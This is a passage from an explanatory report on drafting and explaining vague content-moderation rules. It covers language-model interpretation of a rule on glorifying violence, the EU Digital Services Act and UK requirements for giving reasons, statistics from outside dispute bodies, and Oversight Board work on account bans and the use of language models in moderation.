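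The two authors based this advice on their experience with earlier models and published no measurements with it. Later experiments support parts of it. Palla and colleagues got their best accuracy from a policy with sections and bullet points, and Weng and colleagues found that moving exceptions could change verdicts.

Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy* describes a newer policy that Vys developed with Zentropi for teenagers' posts about suicide and self-harm. The policy assigns each type of post one of four actions: removal, a warning plus exclusion from recommendations, exclusion from recommendations alone, or no restriction. The version for ages 13 to 15 removes posts expressing active suicidal thoughts, while the version for ages 13 to 17 leaves them up with a warning. Vys chose the stricter treatment because evidence about younger teenagers was incomplete,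 and accepted that it would remove some harmless posts. People labelled more than 1,100 examples under both versions, including extra cases that called for removal because such cases are rare. Vys acknowledges that this style of drafting sacrifices flexibility for consistency. Zentropi sells moderation tools, and the account includes no error rates.

### Rewriting the rule on violence

The policy team in the running example could start by adding the narrow reading it adopted on 9 June:

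> Remove content that glorifies violence. Content glorifies violence if it celebrates cruelty or praises more force than someone needed to stop an attack or a crime.

Suppose the team decides the right outcome for four posts, then has ten interpreters apply the old rule and the new draft to each one. The invented results show how many voted to remove each post, with entropy in brackets.

| Post | Team's decision | Old rule | First draft |
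|---|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper's clip | Keep | 6 of 10 (0.97) | 0 of 10 (0) |
| A boxing knockout captioned "Destroyed him!" | Keep | 1 of 10 (0.47) | 9 of 10 (0.47) |
| A man shoots a teenager riding off on a stolen bicycle, captioned "Great shot, only way to stop him" | Remove | 9 of 10 (0.47) | 0 of 10 (0) |
| A poem calling a mass killer a hero, with no mention of the attack | Remove | 10 of 10 (0) | 4 of 10 (0.97) |

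The majority verdict is right on only one post under the draft, down from three under the old rule, even though the fall in average entropy from 0.48 to 0.36 makes the draft look clearer. The boxer wasn't stopping a crime, so any force he used was more than he needed to stop one. The shot may have been the only way to stop the theft, so the draft permits praise for it. The poem praises a person and doesn't mention force. For the boxing clip, the entropy is the same under both versions even though the verdict has reversed.

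A second draft handles all four posts:

> Remove content that glorifies violence, which means praising, celebrating or calling for a violent act, or honouring someone for committing one. This includes praise for hurting someone who has surrendered or is no longer a threat, and tributes to killers for their attacks, even if the tribute doesn't describe the attack. It does not include sport between willing participants, fiction, news reporting or condemnation of violence. It also does not include praise for force that stopped an attack or a crime in progress, if the force was no greater than necessary. Deadly force qualifies for this exclusion only if it protected someone from death or serious injury. If a post doesn't show whether an exclusion applies, leave it up, keep it out of recommendations and escalate it.

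The rule has grown from five words to more than 120 and still gives the wrong result for some posts. It would remove a message thanking a soldier for fighting in a war, because the message honours someone for violent acts. An exception for soldiers would raise the question of which armies count. The exclusion for fiction would protect an AI-generated video in which a cheering crowd beats a real mayor. A user could post footage of an unprovoked beating and falsely caption it "Caught him robbing an old lady", and the exclusion for stopping a crime might keep the post up.

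### Costs of clearer wording

The false caption shows that users can learn what to claim by reading a precise exception. O'Herlihy and Català note that overly specific policies can create loopholes, and say Reddit deliberately keeps its rules flexible enough for new situations. The team doesn't have to close every gap, because Kaplow's argument about volume supports sending rare questions to a person.

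Longer policies are also harder to maintain. Willner and Chakrabarti concede that their style of policy can be laborious to write and too repetitive for people to read easily. In the Bluesky study, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, 40.1% of the policy's 177 rules went uncited by both Gemma and Qwen. A team could review such rules and delete the unnecessary ones, after checking that none covers a rare but serious harm.

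Clarifying a vague rule might also end the team's agreement on it, if colleagues accepted the rule because each could read it in their own way. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues looked for this effect in two large public discussions and found that more ambiguous statements didn't attract broader support. A policy team may behave differently from the public, though.

The most serious risk is that a team mistakes agreement among models for a correct reading. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) gives an example from software. A language model was asked to turn a description of a programming task into a formal specification, but the description left unclear how to treat an empty word. The model's answers mostly agreed within each of two languages, but the most common reading in one was not the most common in the other. Someone who had tried only one language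 would have seen strong agreement and missed the ambiguity.

A platform can reduce this risk by using models from different developers and several wordings of the policy. It also needs answers from the rule-writers, because every model on the panel may misread the policy in the same way. After the last edit, the team could label 200 posts it hasn't used in drafting, including some that users have worded to exploit the exceptions. If the panel unanimously keeps a post the team would remove, the wording needs another change, even though the entropy of the panel's decisions is zero.

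## The reasons owed to users, and review from outside

Even if a policy team rewrites its rule, records its interpretation and tests its software, the uploader of the shopkeeper's clip may learn only that his post was removed. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) determines what a platform must tell him and who else can review the decision.

### What the Digital Services Act demands

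Article 14, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires a platform's terms to include information on the policies, procedures and tools it uses for moderation, including algorithmic decision-making and human review. The language must be "clear, plain, intelligible, user-friendly and unambiguous". This could be interpreted as requiring platforms to remove the doubts they can, for example by publishing a definition their reviewers already use. That interpretation is more workable than a literal one, which might rule out the word "glorifies" altogether. The duty to give information on "any policies" arguably extends to enforcement guidance, though a platform could reply that a summary is enough.

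Article 14 also requires platforms to apply their terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with due regard for fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. These rights normally bind governments. *Using Terms and Conditions to Apply Fundamental Rights to Content Moderation* concludes that Article 14 could, in principle, make them apply between platforms and users, but only within the framework of European and international human rights standards. The uploader could then challenge the platform's reading of its policy, and might argue that a ban on all praise for self-defence restricts more speech than the platform needs to.

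Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a post, stops payments or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons by the date the restriction begins, if it has the user's contact details. The second column below assumes that software removed the shopkeeper's clip under the broad reading.

| What the statement must contain | For the shopkeeper's clip |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | Permanent removal throughout the EU |
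| The facts and circumstances relied on | One blow during a burglary, with a caption asking for "more of this" |
| Any use of automation to detect the post or make the decision | Software found and removed the clip |
| The term of the contract relied on | The rule against glorifying violence |
| Why the content is incompatible with that term | The platform counts praise for any violent act as glorification |
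| How the user can seek redress | A complaint, a dispute body or a court |

The list doesn't expressly include who chose the reading of the rule, which exceptions the platform considered or why it rejected the opposite outcome. But the statement must also be as precise and specific "as reasonably possible", and must reasonably allow the user to use the routes to redress effectively. This is a good reason to state the reading whenever the outcome depends on it. A platform's objection that it can't reasonably give individual reasoning for millions of removals is weak here, because it could use the same sentence about self-defence for every vigilante clip.

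Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must send a reasoned decision, made under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". These conditions apply to the decision on the complaint, so the original removal can be fully automatic. The word "supervision" also leaves room for a language model to draft the answer and an employee to approve it after a glance. This would be a weak safeguard if the model's rationale tends to persuade reviewers.

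A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to a certified outside body under Article 21, free or for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, though both sides must engage in good faith, and the user can go to court at any stage. Most micro and small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 but must still provide statements of reasons.

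### The British test for illegal content

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 uses a different test for the narrower question of whether content is illegal. A service should treat content as illegal if it has "reasonable grounds to infer" that it is. According to the *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2024) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, the service needs reasonable grounds to infer that every element of a particular offence is present, including the person's state of mind. It must also have no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. This is a lower standard than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. The information a service must take into account depends partly on its size and on whether a person or software makes the judgement.

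To call the shopkeeper's clip illegal, a platform would have to identify an offence, such as encouraging an assault, and consider what the uploader intended. A score of 0.97 for glorifying violence covers neither the offence nor the intent. The British test also requires a check for defences, whereas Article 17 doesn't expressly require a platform to discuss exceptions.

However, the test concerns only illegality. A platform can prohibit lawful praise for violence in its terms and remove the clip on that basis without inferring that anyone committed an offence. Article 17 is more useful to the uploader then, because it also requires the platform to explain decisions based on its terms. Nearly all moderation decisions in the EU are made on that basis.

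### Enforcement so far

In October 2025, the European Commission issued preliminary findings about appeals on Facebook and Instagram. The Irish Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to police illegal content online* (2025) reported that Meta's process made it difficult for users to explain why they disagreed with a decision. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, a law firm's summary, said the process didn't appear to let users explain at all. Without that chance, the uploader of the shopkeeper's clip couldn't raise self-defence.

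No final decision on Articles 14, 17 or 20 appears to have followed by early October 2026. The Commission's first non-compliance decision under the DSA fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches, including its deceptive blue checkmarks and inadequate advertising archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). In July 2026, the Commission made another preliminary finding against Meta, but that case is about features such as infinite scroll (European Commission, 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*). Platforms therefore still have little official guidance on how specifically they must explain a vague rule.

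### What the statements contain

Online platforms must send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to the DSA Transparency Database, which the Commission opened in September 2023. *LLMs to the Rescue* (Aspromonte, Ferraris and colleagues, 2024) summarises three early studies of the database. Drolsbach and Pröllochs examined 156 million statements from two months and found that 49% of the restrictions fell under "scope of platform service", a category that reveals little about what a user did wrong. An earlier study by Trujillo and colleagues covered 195 million statements and found inconsistencies at TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat.

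The third study, by Kaushal and colleagues, is the most relevant to vague rules. It analysed 131 million statements from November 2023, of which 99.8% cited a breach of the platform's terms. Of those, 99.9% had no link to the terms. The statements also described the facts behind the decisions too imprecisely for users to tell which part of a post had caused the problem.

These findings come from the database's first months, and a user may receive more detail than the platform puts in the public record. But Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci's finding about X's supposedly manual decisions suggests that even a statement with every required field filled in can give the user false information.

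Aspromonte and colleagues tried to repair the statements with language models. They collected 7,000 statements from Booking.com, LinkedIn and Reddit, along with the terms and community guidelines in force at the time. For each statement, their system searched those documents for the most relevant passages. One model instance then removed irrelevant text, and another wrote an explanation that named the rule and gave examples of what it covers.

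The team tested the system with GPT-4o-mini and with Mistral-7B, a small open model. Three experts in moderation and the DSA rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

| Quality rated | Range of average scores across platforms and models |
|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.0–4.9 |
| Accuracy | 3.8–4.7 |
| Coherence | 4.1–4.9 |
| Readability | 4.6–5.0 |

"Accuracy" here means only that the explanation kept the relevant information from the terms. The system had no way to find the real reason for the restriction because the database doesn't include the posts. In one example, an explanation generated for a Reddit user said that their post had broken Rule 3, on sharing intimate images without consent, and listed several kinds of image the rule covers, but the system couldn't identify which of them the post contained.

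The researchers had the experts rate only one statement per category for each platform, because statements within a category were "remarkably similar". A user whose clip shows self-defence might therefore receive the same wording as one who praised a massacre.

A platform could use the method better than outsiders can, because it has both the post and the record of the decision. The language model would need to draft the notice from that record. With only the post and the public rule, it might write a clear explanation based on an interpretation of the rule that nobody had applied.

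### Results from outside dispute bodies

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers decisions on Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre received more than 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of which were eligible. Its reviewers check whether a platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions it applies on human rights grounds. When they could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

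| Type of dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content removed, all policies | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content removed under rules on violence and crime | 20 | 60% |
| Content left up, all policies | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Content left up despite a report of violence or crime | 183 | 75% |
| Account suspended | Under 150 | 35% |

Reviewers found mistakes in both directions in the two rows on violence and crime, which suggests that making these rules stricter or more lenient wouldn't fix the problem. But with only 20 removals, the true rate for similar disputes could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

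As with internal appeals, users choose which decisions to dispute, so none of these percentages is an error rate. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 2% of the removals are wrong. If 10% of the users whose posts were wrongly removed bring a dispute, but only 0.2% of the other users do, an outside body will receive 200 justified complaints and 196 unjustified ones. It will overturn 51% of the disputed decisions, even though 98% of all the removals were correct.

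Campaigning organisations select cases too. Three groups that focus on hate speech brought over 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, and they won 68% of them. The success rate for the remaining disputes of this type would be a little under 60%.

The platforms also affect which cases reviewers see. In 7,378 cases, or 72% of all decisions, the platform didn't supply the content and Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user by default. If it had counted these as ordinary victories, users would have won 88% of the time. Default decisions don't show whether the platform applied its rule correctly, and many users are frustrated to receive one.

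*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares reports from five dispute bodies. At User Rights, a German body, the platform's decision turned out to be unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, compared with 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. The higher figure includes cases that User Rights decided without seeing the content. Eder, Russo and colleagues work either for User Rights or for a company that sells moderation software, and both employers benefit if platforms take dispute settlement seriously.

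Users choose the dispute body and platforms pay its fees, so a body that often rules for users may attract more business. The DSA limits this incentive to favour users by requiring that members' pay doesn't depend on the outcome and that fees don't exceed costs. Publishing more reasoned decisions would let outsiders judge whether the bodies are too generous to users.

Platforms often change nothing after a user wins a dispute. Eder and colleagues report that the final treatment of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but about 13% at Meta's platforms. Users got the result they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and under 7% of Meta cases. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the disputes from the three campaign groups and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

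Outside review is also limited when a rule is vague, because reviewers who overturn a decision may have found a mistake or may simply prefer a different reading from the platform's. One of the centre's cases concerned a TikTok account suspended over a post that praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment. The reviewers agreed with TikTok that the post promoted or incited violence. Nothing in the published summary suggests that the brick stopped a crime, so the post would count as glorification under both the broad and narrow readings in the running example. The reviewers would have to choose between those readings to decide whether the shopkeeper's clip should have been removed.

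Winning the dispute would restore only one clip, because the centre decides individual disputes and doesn't make general observations about policy. The platform could go on removing similar clips. To avoid this, it should refer any reversal that depends on a vague term to its policy team. Eder and colleagues also suggest that platforms use trends in reasoned decisions to revise inconsistently applied policies, thresholds and moderator training.

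### Disabled accounts

Users who lose an entire account have the most at stake, but outside review is weakest for them. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, and Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100. The Oversight Board's charter doesn't allow it to hear these complaints.

Meta itself can refer such a case to the Oversight Board, and it first did so in the Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published on 4 June. Two posts by the account, which had more than 70,000 Instagram followers, showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that these threats justified a permanent ban.

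The rule was clear enough in that case, but the Board criticised how Meta decides on bans more generally. Meta can disable an account after one "egregious" violation or after a series of strikes. According to one Meta page, a 30-day restriction on creating content may follow five strikes, but according to another it follows ten. Meta told the Board that when it decides whether to disable an account over a single violation, it considers factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board warned that such broad factors could lead reviewers to different outcomes without good reason, and recommended a more detailed framework that still leaves room for context.

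The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms for submission. Many came from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or believed its reason was false. Some had received no explanation, and others said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. People with bad experiences are more likely to comment, so the number of comments doesn't measure how often Meta makes mistakes. The comments are better evidence of what users need to know after a ban.

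The Oversight Board set out principles for the whole industry. A notice should identify the rule and the penalty, explain how to appeal, and disclose the role of automation and of any government request. Users should still be able to see the reasons and appeal after losing access to their accounts. Appeals should let them write their own arguments, perhaps with tags for exceptions such as satire or news reporting. Platforms shouldn't put a decision through the same automated process again on appeal, and should prioritise human review for edge cases.

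When the policy wording doesn't settle a case, the last principle requires that an appeal reach someone who can decide what the rule means. Sending the shopkeeper's clip to a different model would satisfy a narrow version of the principle, but both models might rely on the same unwritten interpretation.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. It expects to do so in later decisions on accounts.

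### The Board's work on language models

When Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI for moderation, the Board welcomed the possibility of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations to users. It also wanted protection against bias and invented output, independent oversight of the transition, and enough data to judge the system's performance. It noted that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Decisions about posts that use them are also the ones that most often need a careful explanation when the rule is vague.

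The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced a research project on 1 October. The Board is asking for comments on when to send posts to human reviewers, how to audit the models and what to tell users about them. Its report will offer guidance to all companies and draw on the Board's early access to Meta's new enforcement system. That access could help the Board ask better questions than outsiders can. But it is confidential, so readers may be unable to check some of the evidence behind the report's conclusions.

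### A notice for the shopkeeper's clip

In the running example, the platform kept the clip up on 2 June but stopped recommending it while the policy team considered the rule. Article 17 covers demotion, but only when the platform imposes it because content is illegal or incompatible with its terms. A platform could argue that it hadn't yet found the clip incompatible with anything. The uploader loses viewers either way, so the platform should send a notice even if the law leaves some doubt. It could write:

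> On 2 June, we stopped recommending your clip of a shopkeeper knocking down a burglar, but it is still on your profile. This restriction applies throughout the EU until our policy team decides what to do, which we expect by 16 June. Software flagged the clip under version 12 of our violence policy, which reads "Remove content that glorifies violence". Further automated checks found that this rule could support either removing the clip or leaving it up. No person has decided yet. Your caption, "Legend. More of this please", could be praise for violence or for stopping a crime, and our policy doesn't specify whether praising force used to stop a crime glorifies violence. You can tell us if we have misunderstood the clip, if an exception such as news reporting applies, or how you think we should read the rule. You can also complain to us within six months, take the dispute to a certified outside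 body at little or no cost, or go to court.

It would be dishonest to state in this notice that the clip glorifies violence, since nobody with authority has decided that. The notice also leaves out the score of 0.97, which could mislead the uploader but should be available to an auditor or dispute body.

After the policy team adopts the narrow reading on 9 June, the platform should tell the uploader what it decided and that the clip has returned to recommendations. It should also publish the reading for anyone planning to post a similar clip.

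Specific reasons can help people evade a platform's rules, as the false caption about a robbery shows. But the platform can explain its reading of "glorifies" without revealing the signals its software uses to detect fake footage or coordinated abuse.

### Whether reasons change behaviour

Some of the best evidence comes from a study of 32 million Reddit posts. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) found that users who received an explanation for a removal had lower odds of another removal later. Explanations from people had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for platforms that can't write each notice by hand. However, moderators didn't choose at random which users received explanations, and they may have given them more often to users who seemed willing to learn.

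A randomised experiment avoids that problem, although it tested rules shown in advance instead of reasons given after a removal. *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms* (Matias, 2019) reports the experiment, which displayed a large Reddit science forum's rules at the top of some discussions. Newcomers' compliance rose by about eight percentage points, and their participation rose by 70%. Telling people what a community expects can therefore change what they post, at least when the rules are fairly clear.

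Notices don't deter everyone. In the Oversight Board's case, Meta restricted the account ten times, and the threats against the journalist still followed. But those restrictions only stopped the user from broadcasting live, and the Board thought faster action on his violations might have given him more chances to correct his behaviour.

A platform could test the effect of a more specific notice. It could give every affected user the statement that Article 17 requires, and also give a random half of them a plain explanation of how it interpreted the rule, with two examples. If 20% of users would normally have another post removed within a month, the platform would need about 6,000 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 18%.

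Fewer removals wouldn't be enough to show that the notice works, because users who are told only that they "glorified violence" may stop posting about self-defence entirely, even when the rule allows it. The platform should therefore also count the permitted posts each group makes on the subject, and ask users to sort a few new examples into allowed and forbidden. If the longer notice works, its readers should misclassify fewer examples of both kinds.
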